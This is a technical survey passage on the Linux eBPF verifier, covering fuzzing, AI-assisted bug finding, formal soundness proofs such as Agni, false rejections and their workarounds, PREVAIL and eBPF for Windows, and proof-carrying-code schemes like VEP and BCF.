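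The researchers tested the specification on 14 errors that earlier fuzzers had found, and it identified all of them. They also gave Buzzer and the fuzzer BRF the exact programs that had exposed the errors Veritas found, and neither detected any. That comparison favours Veritas because most of those errors were false rejections, which Buzzer and BRF were not designed to find.

The specification makes testing slow. One check takes about ten seconds on average, so a machine with 224 processor cores tests only about 25 programs per second. The specification also covers only 50 of the 455 kernel functions that programs could call, and the generated programs exercised 32% of the verifier's branches.

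### Finding errors by reading the code

People can also look for errors by reading the verifier's source code. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it for the eBPF Foundation in 2024. By 2026, AI models were doing the same kind of work on a much larger scale.

On 6 September 2026, Linus Torvalds merged 86 commits that Starovoitov described as mainly fixing verifier errors reported by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Carlini is credited in at least 20 fixes made that month. In December, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), which Carlini co-wrote, compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs and found that the simplest methods worked best. Logic bugs break a rule the software is meant to follow but rarely cause a failure that automated tools can detect.

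Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, identifies the two most successful methods for finding flaws. In the first, Anthropic's model Claude read the source code for flaws. In the second, it tried to prove informally that the code was correct, and each step it could not prove pointed to a possible error. Claude found more than 100 flaws in the eBPF verifier.

One of the errors Carlini reported involves a null check against a register instead of the constant 0:

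```
r6 = 1
if r0 == 0 goto look       // r0 is a random number
r6 = 0
look: r0 = map lookup      // null if the key is missing
if r0 == r6 goto out
r1 = *(u8 *)(r0 + 0)
out: ...
```

The verifier first followed the path where R6 is 0. On that path the comparison is a valid null check, so the read is safe. But the verifier did not mark R6 as precise, although the check depends on its value, so it skipped the path where R6 is 1. If the key is missing on that path, R0 is null and differs from 1, so the program reads through a null pointer.

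On the day Zingerman's fix for this error was merged, Starovoitov also merged four other fixes by Zingerman for calls that accept null as an argument. The verifier had again relied on a register being zero without marking it as precise. One of the four omissions dated from Linux 5.3, which introduced precision marks, so it had gone undetected through seven years of fuzzing and review.

In other reports, the verifier let programs use pointers after their protection ended, or checked functions under the wrong assumption about whether they could sleep. Another error involved a harmless program of 131,072 jumps, which kept the kernel busy for a long time after verification, and the user could not interrupt it.

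### What a proof has to show

Testing and review can find errors in the verifier but cannot show that none remain. A proof can rule out errors, but only for the property it states and the code it covers. Researchers at Rutgers University began by proving that the verifier tracks numbers soundly, because memory safety depends on that tracking.

For each arithmetic instruction, the verifier has an abstract operator, which takes descriptions of the inputs and returns a description of the result. Let *f* be the real operation, *g* the abstract operator, and γ(*a*) the set of values that description *a* allows. The operator is sound if, for all descriptions *a*₁ and *a*₂ and all values *x*₁ and *x*₂:

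if *x*₁ ∈ γ(*a*₁) and *x*₂ ∈ γ(*a*₂), then *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ∈ γ(*g*(*a*₁, *a*₂))

For example, if one register is between 0 and 100 and another is between 3 and 5, the description of their sum has to include every number from 3 to 105. Because the verifier keeps several descriptions of each number, the inputs and the result each have to satisfy all of their own descriptions.

The Rutgers group first wrote its proofs by hand. It proved tnum addition correct but could not prove the kernel's multiplication correct, so it designed a new multiplication algorithm that it could prove, which Linux adopted in version 5.14. The verifier changes too often for people to keep such proofs up to date, so the group built Agni, a tool that generates the formulas from the kernel's source. *Verifying the Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues) describes the tool.

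### From C code to formulas

Agni works in four steps, which Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues set out in *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier of the Linux Kernel*:

1. It compiles the verifier's C code into the intermediate form that the clang compiler uses before producing machine code.
2. It removes everything that does not affect the chosen abstract operator.
3. It turns each remaining instruction into an equation over bit patterns. An instruction that picks one of two values, for instance, becomes "if the condition is 1, the result equals the first value, otherwise the second".
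4. It adds the soundness condition and asks a solver for values that satisfy all the equations but break the condition.

If no such values exist, the operator is sound for every input. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample, such as two descriptions and two numbers whose sum is missing from the result. A kernel developer may find the counterexample hard to interpret, so Agni also looks for a program that triggers the error. It tries sequences of arithmetic instructions that end with the faulty one, shortest first.

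Shachnai and colleagues report 27 previously unknown errors in 16 kernel versions from 4.14 to 5.19. Patches written for other reasons had already fixed them. According to LWN's *Leading items* (2025), the group showed that the verifier's tracking of numbers was sound in kernels from 5.13 onwards.

### Operators that are unsound on their own

Some of Agni's counterexamples could not occur in a real program. After every operation, the verifier runs domain reduction, which uses the descriptions to tighten one another, so the next operator only receives descriptions that reduction can't tighten further. The operators passed once the researchers added this restriction to their condition, but six were unsound when tested without it: the 64-bit and 32-bit forms of AND, OR and XOR.

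The cause is easier to see with eight-bit numbers, where the bit pattern for 200 represents −56 when read as a signed number. Suppose both inputs to an AND have the signed range [0, 127] and the unsigned range [0, 200]. The operator calculated an unsigned range of [0, 200] for the result. Since neither input could be negative, it copied those bounds into the signed range, which became [0, −56]. That range contains no numbers, although the result of the AND could be 5, for example.

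In the running verifier, reduction would already have cut the unsigned inputs to [0, 127], so the copy would have been correct. No program could exploit the error, but a later change to reduction might have exposed it.

The error also slowed the proofs, because Agni had to include reduction in the formula for each operator and the code for reduction kept growing. *Leading items* reports that the formula for one operator was about 5,000 lines long, only 700 of which described the operator itself. Shachnai and colleagues changed the six operators to copy the ends only if they form a valid signed range, and otherwise to allow every signed value. They could then prove each operator separately and prove reduction once, because the two together are sound if an operator's result includes every possible value and reduction never removes a possible value.

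| Linux version | Time with combined formulas | Time with separate proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 4.14 | About 2.5 hours | Under 5 minutes |
| 5.13 | About 10 hours | Under 5 minutes |
| 5.19 | About 36 hours | Under 15 minutes |
| 6.4 | Not finished after weeks | Under 15 minutes |
| 6.8 | Not finished after weeks | Under 30 minutes |

Kernel developers accepted the fix in 2024, and some have used Agni to check their own changes. According to Linux Plumbers Conference's *Agni*, the aim is to run the tool regularly on new kernels and proposed patches, which requires it to finish within a few hours and work on each kernel without being modified. Avoiding modifications is difficult because Agni depends on details of the compiler's intermediate form. In 2025 the researchers expected Agni to stop working once the kernel required version 15 of the LLVM compiler tools, which no longer provide some of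 the type information it uses. They asked the kernel's developers to describe parts of the verifier in a simpler language that proofs could use as input.

### Proofs after the move to circular ranges

Vishwanathan and colleagues report that Agni's proofs of arithmetic and comparisons now extend to Linux 7.1-rc1. They also used the solver Z3 and the proof assistant Lean to verify `tnum_step`, which finds the next member of a tnum. But Linux 7.2 replaced the four interval domains with circular ranges, so the Agni proofs for 7.1-rc1 cover code that has since changed.

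Zingerman used CBMC, a bounded model checker, to check the function in the new code that pruning relies on to test whether one circular range contains another. CBMC converts C code into a logical formula, following each loop up to a fixed number of iterations, and searches for inputs that break a stated property. For a function without loops, this covers every input. The check gives strong evidence for that function, but it does not show that every operation on circular ranges is sound.

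### An AI-assisted proof for another verifier

The Data Plane Development Kit (DPDK), a set of libraries for fast packet processing outside the kernel, has its own eBPF verifier. In *AI-Assisted Formal Verification of the DPDK eBPF Verifier*, Khalili and Cauli (2026) describe using a language model to prove one property of this verifier: every function that tracks ranges leaves the minimum no greater than the maximum, for both signed and unsigned ranges.

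The model read the verifier's source and identified 27 such functions. It wrote test code for each and ran CBMC and a similar tool, ESBMC, to search for counterexamples. It then explained the counterexamples, wrote fixes and used ESBMC and the proof tool Frama-C to show that the fixed functions preserved the property. Neither CBMC nor ESBMC could finish checking the multiplication and division functions, but Frama-C could. The first results took about three hours, and the work exposed more than 15 errors.

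One of these errors also shows the limits of the property. The code for division divided the smallest signed 64-bit number by −1, which overflows and can crash the program. The language model suggested handling this case separately, which would have prevented the crash and satisfied the property. But the verifier would still have been doing signed division, which is wrong because division in DPDK's eBPF is always unsigned.

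A function that always returned [0, 0] would pass this proof and still be unsound, because a valid range is not necessarily a correct one. Conversely, Agni's soundness proofs held in Linux while the verifier produced invalid, inverted ranges on dead branches. Khalili and Cauli call their work a first step and list termination, memory safety and type safety among the properties still to prove.

### The unproved parts of the Linux verifier

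The Linux proofs also leave out most of the verifier, including pruning, pointer types, and the tracking of references and locks. There is no proof that the verifier as a whole accepts only safe programs. Lyu and colleagues attribute the lack of wider proofs to the verifier's size and how quickly it changes.

Recent errors have been concentrated in these parts. Veritas found three cases in which the verifier accepted unsafe programs, and they came from a missing precision mark, a missing type check and a wrongly marked stack slot. Of the 20 fixes from September 2026 that credit Carlini, none corrected the scalar arithmetic that Agni covers. They concerned pruning, pointers, locks, object lifetimes and instruction rewriting, among other things. This suggests that the proofs work where they apply, though it may also mean that fuzzers had already found most of the arithmetic errors.

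Srinivas Narayana, one of Agni's developers, presented a plan for proving pruning correct in 2025. *Leading items* describes eight conditions that together would be enough. Four are assumptions about how the kernel calls the verifier and what counts as safe, so people would have to check them by hand. Agni already covers the fifth, the soundness of arithmetic. The sixth is that the verifier correctly determines which registers a program may read later. Narayana proposed to establish this with a set of tests that provably includes every possible case.

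The seventh condition is about comparing a new state with a saved one. Agni has already proved correct the function that checks whether one register's possible values include another's. The comparison also has to account for registers that only one of the two paths has written, and no one has yet formally stated the rules for those.

The last condition is the hardest, because the verifier sometimes ignores differences between values. Suppose R3 is between 5 and 25 on one path and 52 on another, and the rest of the program is safe whenever R3 is less than 64. The verifier can skip the second path even though 52 is outside the first range. A general proof that this is safe needs the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition that makes the rest of the program safe, which here is R3 < 64. Every value the verifier still allows after ignoring such differences must meet that precondition.

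Narayana plans to take a weakest-precondition algorithm that has already been proved correct and test exhaustively that the verifier is never more permissive than the algorithm. The verifier could instead use such an algorithm itself, which could make it easier to prove correct. This could also make verification faster, since Narayana found that Linux 6.12 missed opportunities to prune.

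## Why does the verifier reject safe programs, and what does that cost?

A verifier that has been proven sound can still reject any number of safe programs. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens in practice in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*. They searched the commit logs of three eBPF projects: Cilium, the load balancer Katran, and Aya, a library for writing eBPF programs in Rust. They found 72 changes that developers had made to get a program past the verifier, and judged the original program safe in every case.

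### Lost relations between values

The verifier describes numbers mostly one register at a time, so it can lose the relation between two of them. This fragment fills the unused part of a 16-byte map value:

```
if r7 > 16 goto out    // r7 = bytes already used
r2 = 16
r2 -= r7               // r2 = bytes left
r1 = r6                // r6 = start of the map value
r1 += r7               // first free byte
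r3 = r8                // source address
call bpf_probe_read_kernel   // copies r2 bytes to r1
```

The offset in R7 and the length in R2 always add up to 16, so the copy stops at the end of the map value. The verifier adds the largest possible offset to the largest possible length, gets 32, and rejects the program. It can link registers that differ by a constant, but here only the sum is constant. A programmer can get around this by making the map value 32 bytes long, although the program will never use the last 16 bytes.

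The verifier can also lose the relation between the bits of one number. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, gives an example that comes down to this:

```
w1 s>>= 31             // copies the sign bit: 0 or -1
w1 &= -134             // 0 or -134
if w1 s> -1 goto out   // only -134 continues
if w1 != -136 goto out // always jumps
r1 = r2                // r2 is uninitialised
```

After the shift, the verifier has the exact range, −1 to 0, but its tnum marks all 32 bits as unknown without recording that they are equal. After the AND, the verifier treats any combination of the bits set in −134 as possible, including −136. It then follows a path that no run can take and rejects the program for reading R2.

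Sun tested 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. A modified verifier accepted 403 of them when user space supplied proofs for the failed checks, so at least those 403 rejections were false. This result does not measure how often the verifier rejects safe programs, because the collection contained only rejected programs, some of them compiled from the same source with different settings.

### What the compiler changes

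Most programmers write eBPF programs in C, but the verifier checks the bytecode. The compiler may rearrange a program in any way that preserves its behaviour, and the result can be harder to verify. In the first section, a program checked that a length `n` was between 1 and 8 before copying that many bytes. A compiler can merge the two comparisons into one:

```
r2 = r6                // r6 = n
r2 += -1
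if r2 > 7 goto out     // jumps unless n is 1 to 8
r2 = r6                // length of the copy
```

The merged test is correct, since subtracting 1 from 0 wraps around to the largest number. But the test bounds `n` − 1 in R2, while the program goes on to use `n` from R6. A verifier that doesn't track how the two registers are related has no bound on R6, so it rejects the copy.

In a case from Cilium, the compiler LLVM copied a packet address with a 32-bit instruction:

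```
r9 = *(u32 *)(r7 + 76)   // start of the packet
w6 = w9                  // 32-bit copy
r2 = *(u8 *)(r6 + 22)    // rejected
```

The kernel's header file declares this context field as a 32-bit number, so LLVM copied only 32 bits. The verifier treats the field as a packet pointer but the 32-bit copy as a scalar, so it rejected the program. The rejection was correct for the bytecode, because the kernel replaces the load with one that fetches a 64-bit address, and the copy would have cut off the upper half. Jia and colleagues still count it as a false rejection. The programmer's C code was correct and showed no sign of the problem. Cilium's developers put the load into inline assembly, which LLVM does not optimise.

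In another case, a program used only the upper 16 bits of a 32-bit value. LLVM shortened the load to those 16 bits, and the verifier rejected the load because it was the wrong size. The developers added the C keyword `volatile`, which makes the compiler perform the load as written. They couldn't solve the problem by turning off optimisation, because many programs pass the verifier only when compiled at optimisation level `-O2`.

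Alden (2024), in *LLVM improvements for BPF verification*, reports a discussion of how compilers could avoid such conflicts. Alan Jowett suggested running a verifier inside LLVM to catch optimisations that make a program unverifiable. But LLVM optimises its own intermediate form, while a verifier needs finished bytecode. Yonghong Song, an LLVM developer, said finer control over individual optimisations would be hard to add.

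### Limits and missing features

A program can also be too large or too complicated for the verifier to finish checking. BMC is a research system that answers requests to the cache server Memcached from inside the kernel. In principle it needs only two programs, one for incoming packets and one for outgoing ones, but its developers split it into seven, connected by tail calls, to stay within the verifier's limits. The programs pass data between them through maps, which takes extra time.

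Even then, code that scanned a packet could exceed the limit. A loop of this kind checks every access:

```c
for (i = 0; i < MAX_LEN && p + 1 <= data_end; i++, p++)
    if (*p == '\n')
        break;
```

Each loop iteration adds more jumps for the verifier to follow, so BMC's developers had to reduce the amount of data BMC could handle. The kernel's limits have risen since then, but a loop that processes a larger packet or has a more complicated body can still exceed them.

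Other safe programs fail because the verifier has no support for something they do:

```c
bpf_spin_lock(&v->lock);
update(v);              /* static function in this file */
bpf_spin_unlock(&v->lock);
```

Until early 2024, the verifier rejected this call whatever `update` did. Until Linux 7.3, it also restricted which types of pointer a program could save on the stack and restore as pointers, a limit described as artificial in the release's merge message.

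Sometimes the verifier requires a check that can never fail. A lookup in an array map always succeeds if the index is a constant within the array's bounds, but before Linux 6.14 the program had to test the result for null anyway. The extra test adds little overhead, but the programmer has to learn that the verifier requires it.

### What developers do about it

Jia and colleagues sorted the changes by type:

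| What the developers did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Split or simplified a program that exceeded a limit | 27 |
| Rewrote source so that LLVM produced different bytecode | 22 |
| Rewrote code to help the verifier keep track of values | 15 |
| Avoided an error in the verifier | 9 |
| Reimplemented a standard function | 1 |

The categories add up to 74, apparently because they include two cases from research systems. The counts come from projects with experienced eBPF developers and leave out anyone who gave up or solved the problem before committing code.

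Some of these changes made the source worse. In Cilium, two branches stored different pointers in one variable and jumped to shared code with `goto`. The verifier treated the variable as a scalar, so the developers moved the shared code into an inlined function that each branch called. Aya's developers had to write their own versions of `memset` and `memcpy`, which fill and copy memory, because the verifier rejected the standard ones.

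### Different kernels, different verdicts

A workaround that passes one kernel's verifier may fail on another's. In one Cilium case, the verifier mishandled constant offsets in context pointers. The kernel's developers had already fixed the error, but not in every version that Cilium's users ran, so Cilium's developers changed their correct program to load on all of them. A new compiler version can cause the same problem on an unchanged kernel by producing different bytecode from the same source. Differences between verifiers also limit Jowett's proposal, since a program that passes a verifier inside the compiler may still fail on some of the kernels where it has to run.

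*In search of a stable BPF verifier* (Alden, 2025) reports that new kernels break existing programs despite the kernel documentation's promise to keep them working, and that the developers try to repair unintended breakages as they occur. Yu pointed out that a patch written for current code may not work in older kernels that still receive fixes, and that the people who test these kernels do not systematically test eBPF.

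Daniel Xu proposed turning the verifier into a module that users could update separately from the kernel. Between Linux 6.3 and 6.13, Xu counted at least 73 bug fixes that changed only the verifier's main source file. Such a module could deliver these fixes, not all of which were for false rejections, to users of older kernels. Borkmann asked whether differences in the available kernel functions caused more trouble. Xu replied that those differences were easier to handle because a function is either present or absent, whereas Xu's production systems ran many different verifiers. Other developers doubted that a module would help, since users often have to wait for new kernel functions anyway.

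### What the studies found

*An Empirical Study on the Challenges of eBPF Application Development* (Deokar, Men and colleagues, August 2024) used a classifier trained on the words in 743 eBPF problems from Stack Overflow to sort them into five topics. One topic was verifier messages and error handling, and the others were maps, tools, performance and integration with the kernel.

XDP and kprobes, which attach programs to kernel functions, accounted for 44.2% of the problems. Questions about other hooks took much longer to resolve, and a handful of users resolved most of the problems. Many questions about tools arose because the documentation no longer matched the code. The verifier is therefore one of several difficulties. The study does not separate false rejections from correct ones, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from imprecise analysis.

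Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined individual rejections in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*. They gathered 936 reports from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's own tests, then rebuilt the programs with clang 18 and tried to load them into Linux 6.15.11. They reproduced 235 rejections and had the developer's fix for each.

In 191 cases the fix changed the program's source, and the researchers classed these as programming errors, such as an unchecked offset or a missing null test. In the other 44, or 19%, the source was correct. Of those, 18 were fixed in the compiler or its settings, 14 in the system's configuration, and 12 in the verifier.

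The 19% may be too low. Adding a redundant check to a safe program also changes its source, so some of the 191 could be false rejections too. The kernel's tests include faulty programs written to test that the verifier rejects them.

The researchers also measured how well error messages identified the cause. In 47% of the rejections, the kernel returned the error code `EINVAL`, which means only "invalid argument". The text messages were more specific, but the most common one, "invalid mem access 'scalar'", appeared in 28 rejections with nine different causes. One of them came from code like this:

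```c
if (ipv4)
    udp = (void *)ipv4 + sizeof(*ipv4);
else
    udp = (void *)ipv6 + sizeof(*ipv6);
if (udp + sizeof(struct udphdr) > data_end)
    return 1;
port = ((struct udphdr *)udp)->dest;   /* rejected */
```

The message pointed to the last line, which follows a correct bounds check. To accept that line, the verifier had to establish that R5, the register holding `udp`, was a packet pointer. It had recorded R5 as one earlier, but on one path R5 had since become the plain number 40, the length of an IPv6 header. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the way the compiler merged the two branches. The verifier's most detailed log contains the state after every instruction, but a developer has to search it backwards to find the change. The researchers' tool, bpfix, does this search automatically and reports where the register lost the required type.

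The verifier's error message can be even further from the cause when the compiler has removed code. *A strange BPF error message* (Alden, 2025) describes a program that read an uninitialised variable. LLVM treated this as impossible and deleted the rest of the function, including its return. The verifier then reported "last insn is not an exit or jmp". The rejection was correct, but the message did not mention the uninitialised variable.

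### The error reports in Linux 7.3

In August 2026, Torvalds merged Dwivedi's redesign of the verifier's error messages for Linux 7.3. The patches include the report for this faulty program, shortened here:

```c
int *p = data;
if ((void *)(p + 1) > data_end)
    return 0;
skb_pull_data1(sk, 0);   /* may move the packet */
*p = 42;
```

The old message was "R7 invalid mem access 'scalar'". The new report keeps that line and adds the following:

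| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Problem | An invalid dereference, under "Register Type Safety" |
| Reason | R7 holds a number, not a pointer |
| Location | The line `*p = 42`, with the matching bytecode |
| Causal path | R7 became a packet pointer; the program passed its bounds check; the call to `skb_pull_data1` invalidated R7 |
| Suggestion | Load the pointer again and repeat the check |

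The verifier builds the causal path by recording branches and register changes as it follows a path through the program, and it discards those entries when it goes back to try another. It normally records them only if the user has asked for a detailed log. When Dwivedi forced recording on for every program in a set of kernel tests, total verification time rose from 9.86 to 11 seconds.

The new reports can reduce the time a developer spends on a false rejection, but they cannot directly reduce the number of false rejections, because they do not change which programs the verifier accepts. Dwivedi's evaluation provides some evidence of the time saving. It used language models in place of human developers and asked them to repair 20 rejected test programs. The share of answers with at least a likely fix was almost the same with the old logs (97.3%) and the new ones (97.0%), but the share with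 a complete fix rose from 72.1% to 82.2%, and the average time per answer fell from 44 seconds to 37. These programs came from the kernel's tests of rejections, so the results are weak evidence about safe programs, where the developer first has to realise that the code is not at fault.

The reports also cover only selected errors. Dwivedi postponed reports for programs that exceed the verifier's limits, although these programs were the largest group in the study by Jia and colleagues. *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.h* lists converting the remaining messages as future work.

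### Why the maintainers accept some false rejections

The maintainers usually judge how much a false rejection matters by whether real programs run into it. When Sun proposed having the kernel check proofs from user space, Starovoitov replied that many of the failures in Sun's collection looked similar and asked which specific gaps caused them. Sun could offer only a rough list of error messages, because there were too many failures to categorise easily. A maintainer who knows the specific gap can judge whether a small change to the verifier would be enough.

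Dwivedi made a similar judgement about stack slots. A program may safely store different types of value in the same slot on different paths. According to LWN, Dwivedi's patches combine the records from the two paths if the types are compatible and otherwise report an error. Handling every case would have required knowing at run time which path the program had taken. Dwivedi checked existing programs and found none that triggered the error.

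Extra precision also makes the verifier harder to maintain. Sun notes that a developer who adds one field to the verifier's state must consider how every instruction affects it, how pruning should compare it, and whether it needs liveness or precision marks. Mistakes in such additions caused several of the vulnerabilities described earlier. More detailed states can also take longer to check, and Gbadamosi and colleagues describe the complexity limit as a constraint on the whole analysis.

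A false rejection usually does less harm than a wrong acceptance, because the developer sees it at once and can change the program. This is less true when the program is already in use, as in the Cilium outage that Vishwanathan and colleagues describe.

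## Can the safety proof be found outside the kernel?

A more precise verifier needs more code and more time, and both are limited in the kernel. A user-space process can use far more memory and large software libraries, and it can crash without taking down the machine. But if the analysis runs there, the kernel needs a way to tell whether to accept the result. eBPF for Windows relies on a signature. Several research systems instead require the process to supply a proof, called a certificate, that the kernel can check.

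### Merging paths

PREVAIL is an independent eBPF verifier that runs as an ordinary program. Gershuni, Amit, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2019), in *Simple and Precise Static Analysis of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, set out its design. Like the Linux verifier, PREVAIL uses abstract interpretation, but it treats branches differently:

```
r1 = 0
if r0 == 0 goto join
r1 = 8
join: ...
```

The Linux verifier checks the code after `join` twice, once with R1 = 0 and once with R1 = 8, unless it can prune one of the paths. PREVAIL merges the two states, records R1 as [0, 8] and continues from there. It keeps only one state for each instruction, however many such branches a program has. This loses precision, because the merged state also allows values that never occur, such as 3.

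If *F*_*i* describes the effect of instruction *i*, and ⊔ merges states, PREVAIL looks for a state *S*_*j* for each instruction *j* such that

*S*_*j* = ⊔ *F*_*i*(*S*_*i*), over all instructions *i* that can run immediately before *j*

For the first instruction, the merge also includes the program's starting state. PREVAIL applies these equations repeatedly until the states stop changing, and the result is called a fixed point. A fixed point covers every run of the program because it includes the starting state and each instruction leads from a covered state to another covered state.

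### Differences between variables

PREVAIL records how variables relate to each other in the zone domain, which consists of limits on differences:

*x* − *y* ≤ *c*

In a limit of the form *x* − *y* ≤ *c*, *x* and *y* are variables and *c* is a constant. If *y* is a variable that always equals 0, the limit is an ordinary upper bound on *x*. Adding two limits can give a new one. For example, if *x* − *y* ≤ 3 and *y* − *z* ≤ 4, then *x* − *z* ≤ 7. Linux keeps these relations only in special cases, such as registers that differ by a constant.

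Zones are useful for loops like this one, which counts the zero bytes in a packet:

```c
for (p = data; p < data_end; p++)
    if (*p == 0)
        zeros++;
```

Let *i* be the distance of `p` from the start of the packet, and *n* the packet's length, which is unknown. At the top of the loop, the analysis proceeds like this:

| Stage | Bounds on *i* | Bound on *i* − *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first iteration | 0 | At most 0 |
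| After merging in one iteration | 0 to 1 | At most 0 |
| After merging in two iterations | 0 to 2 | At most 0 |
| After widening | At least 0 | At most 0 |

The upper bound on *i* rises each round, so the analysis could take as many rounds as a packet can have bytes. Widening avoids this by dropping the bound that keeps changing and keeping the stable ones. In the next round, the loop test lowers the limit on *i* − *n* to −1 and the increment raises it back to 0, so nothing changes and PREVAIL has reached a fixed point. Inside the loop, *i* − *n* ≤ −1 means the packet contains the byte at `p`, so the read is safe for packets of any length. If widening drops too much, a further step called narrowing can restore some of the bounds.

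A fixed point proves that each iteration of a loop is safe, but not that the loop ends. PREVAIL has a separate termination check, which is off by default according to the project's documentation, vbpf's *PREVAIL*.

### Precision, time and memory

Gershuni and colleagues tested PREVAIL on hundreds of real programs and found that it produced no more false rejections than the Linux verifier of the time, which did not yet support loops. Zones were as precise in practice as octagons and polyhedra, two domains that require more computation. SeaHorn (2019), a post by some of PREVAIL's developers, reports that PREVAIL checked each of 192 programs in under five seconds and proved all but one of them safe.

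Later measurements were less favourable to PREVAIL. In *Performance evaluation of the Linux kernel eBPF verifier*, Derri, Lawall and Lazri (2025) repeated the comparison on 144 of those programs. Linux 6.10 accepted all 144. The 2019 version of PREVAIL accepted 143 and the latest version only 140, which they suspected was a regression. PREVAIL's time and memory use also grew with program size. The time axis on their chart of Linux verifiers alone goes no higher than one second, while the charts that include PREVAIL extend to 11 seconds and 1.4 gigabytes.

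PREVAIL was faster than the Linux verifier, however, on programs that compare strings in two loops of up to 200 iterations, because it reached a fixed point without going through every iteration.

### PREVAIL on Windows

eBPF for Windows is a Microsoft project that runs eBPF programs in the Windows kernel. In the design that Microsoft (2021) announced, a library sends the bytecode to PREVAIL, which runs in a protected process outside the kernel. The kernel accepts what this process reports because the process's code has a signature from a key that the kernel trusts. PREVAIL does not send a proof.

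That design conflicted with Hypervisor-protected Code Integrity, a Windows security feature meant to stop programs from writing new machine code into kernel memory and then making it executable. A JIT compiler does exactly this. Microsoft (2022) therefore added a native mode, in which the developer compiles an eBPF program into a signed Windows driver. According to Scorpio Software's *Introduction to eBPF for Windows*, Microsoft is phasing out the JIT mode, and PREVAIL verifies the program during native compilation, which fails if PREVAIL rejects it. In native mode, the kernel on the user's machine checks the driver's signature and never examines the bytecode.

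In September 2026, OpenCVE (2026) listed CVE-2026-53706, a flaw in PREVAIL with a severity score of 8.8. PREVAIL accepted 32-bit additions and subtractions on pointers. Such an instruction zeroes the upper half of the register, so adding 8 to the hexadecimal address ffff888012345678 leaves 12345680. The program then uses the wrong address, even though PREVAIL has marked the program as safe. Version 0.2.4 fixed the error.

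The flaw arose because PREVAIL's code did not check whether an instruction was the 32-bit or the 64-bit form, and it was unrelated to merging or zones. Similar missing checks caused several Linux vulnerabilities. Running a verifier outside the kernel protects the kernel if the verifier crashes, but not if the kernel acts on an incorrect result. PREVAIL is therefore still part of the trusted computing base on Windows.

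In *Mitigating Bugs in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, Gerhorst (2025) suggested using PREVAIL on Linux as a second check, so that each verifier could catch the other's errors without adding run-time overhead. The two implementations should be as different as possible, or they may share the same error. The drawback is that a program has to pass both. With the newest versions that Derri and colleagues tested, both would have accepted 140 of the 144 programs.

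### Proof-carrying code

In their 1996 work on safe kernel extensions, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, another way to avoid trusting the analyser. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the kernel checks the proof. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) notes that proof-carrying code had already been used with the original BPF.

The scheme relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Software that looks for a proof may have to search through an enormous number of possibilities, and for some safe programs it will never find one. The kernel only has to go through a finite list of steps and confirm that each one follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule, such as the rule that "A" follows from "A and B". It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or with what tools. If an attacker changes a step, the kernel rejects the proof unless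 the new step also follows from the rules.

According to Sun, a modern solver, a program that searches for safety proofs, has more than 500,000 lines of code, while a checker for its proofs has about 5,000.

### Proofs for whole programs

*A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021) applied the scheme to eBPF with a prototype named Exoverifier, or ExoBPF. It modeled eBPF in the proof assistant Lean as a machine that moves from one state to the next and gets stuck, with no next state, at an unsafe operation. A program is safe if it can never get stuck. Any proof of this in Lean's logic would be accepted, so different applications could use different methods to find one.

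The researchers built two proof generators. One was an abstract interpreter like the Linux verifier, written in Lean and proved correct once for all programs. The proof for a particular program then had to show that the interpreter is correct and that it accepts the program. The first part was 28 megabytes and took 7.5 seconds to check. For an example program, the second part was 8 kilobytes and took 1.3 seconds. A kernel could store the result of the first check, but 1.3 seconds is still long for one small program. The other generator turned the program into a logical formula for a solver. It handled more programs, but its proofs were larger and took longer to check.

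Exoverifier also lacked Spectre defences and the rewriting that Linux does after verification. Adopting it would have meant adding a Lean proof checker to the kernel and maintaining the generators in a language few kernel developers know. Cai and colleagues report that the project ended and that its proofs were very large.

*VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gets part of the proof from the programmer, who adds annotations to the C source. One kind of annotation is a loop invariant, which is a statement that holds at the start and end of every iteration. For a function that fills an array, the invariant includes 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*. The first tool checks the annotated source with a solver and records the proofs. VEP's compiler then translates the code, annotations and proofs into bytecode. The last tool, designed for the kernel, checks the bytecode, using the proofs wherever one statement must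 imply another.

VEP's proofs are long even for simple facts. It takes 138 lines to prove that if *x* is at least 0 and below 100, it is between 0 and 100 after the program adds 1 to it. For ten sample programs from the Linux kernel, with 618 lines of source, the programmers wrote 76 lines of annotations and the solver produced 64,840 lines of proof.

Wu and colleagues compared VEP with Linux 5.15 and a 2024 version of PREVAIL on programs they knew to be safe. The times for VEP are for its bytecode checker only:

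| Programs | Linux | PREVAIL | VEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux samples | 9 of 10, 0.94 ms | 10 of 10, 12.48 ms | 10 of 10, 8.42 ms |
| PREVAIL samples | 6 of 10, 0.71 ms | 8 of 10, 13.88 ms | 10 of 10, 2.76 ms |
| String functions | 3 of 10, 1.83 ms | 1 of 10, 39.89 ms | 10 of 10, 2.63 ms |

All three tools rejected ten further programs that were unsafe. VEP's perfect score depended on someone first writing suitable annotations, so it is not comparable to the scores of tools that ran without them. Its checker was also slower than the Linux verifier in every group, although checking a proof is supposed to be easier than finding one. The programs were so small that the Linux verifier had little searching to do.

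### Proofs only where the verifier fails

Sun's eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), posted for Linux in November 2025, keeps the existing verifier and uses proofs only to rescue programs it would otherwise reject. When a check fails, BCF does the following:

1. The verifier works backwards to find the instructions that affect the failed check.
2. It goes through them again with symbols in place of values, recording each calculation exactly instead of approximating it.
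3. It combines these formulas into a condition that would have to be true for the program to do something unsafe at that point.
4. The kernel saves the verifier's state and sends the condition to the process that is loading the program.
5. The solver cvc5 searches for a proof that the condition can never be true, and the process submits the proof.
6. The kernel checks the proof, corrects the verifier's record and continues from where it stopped.

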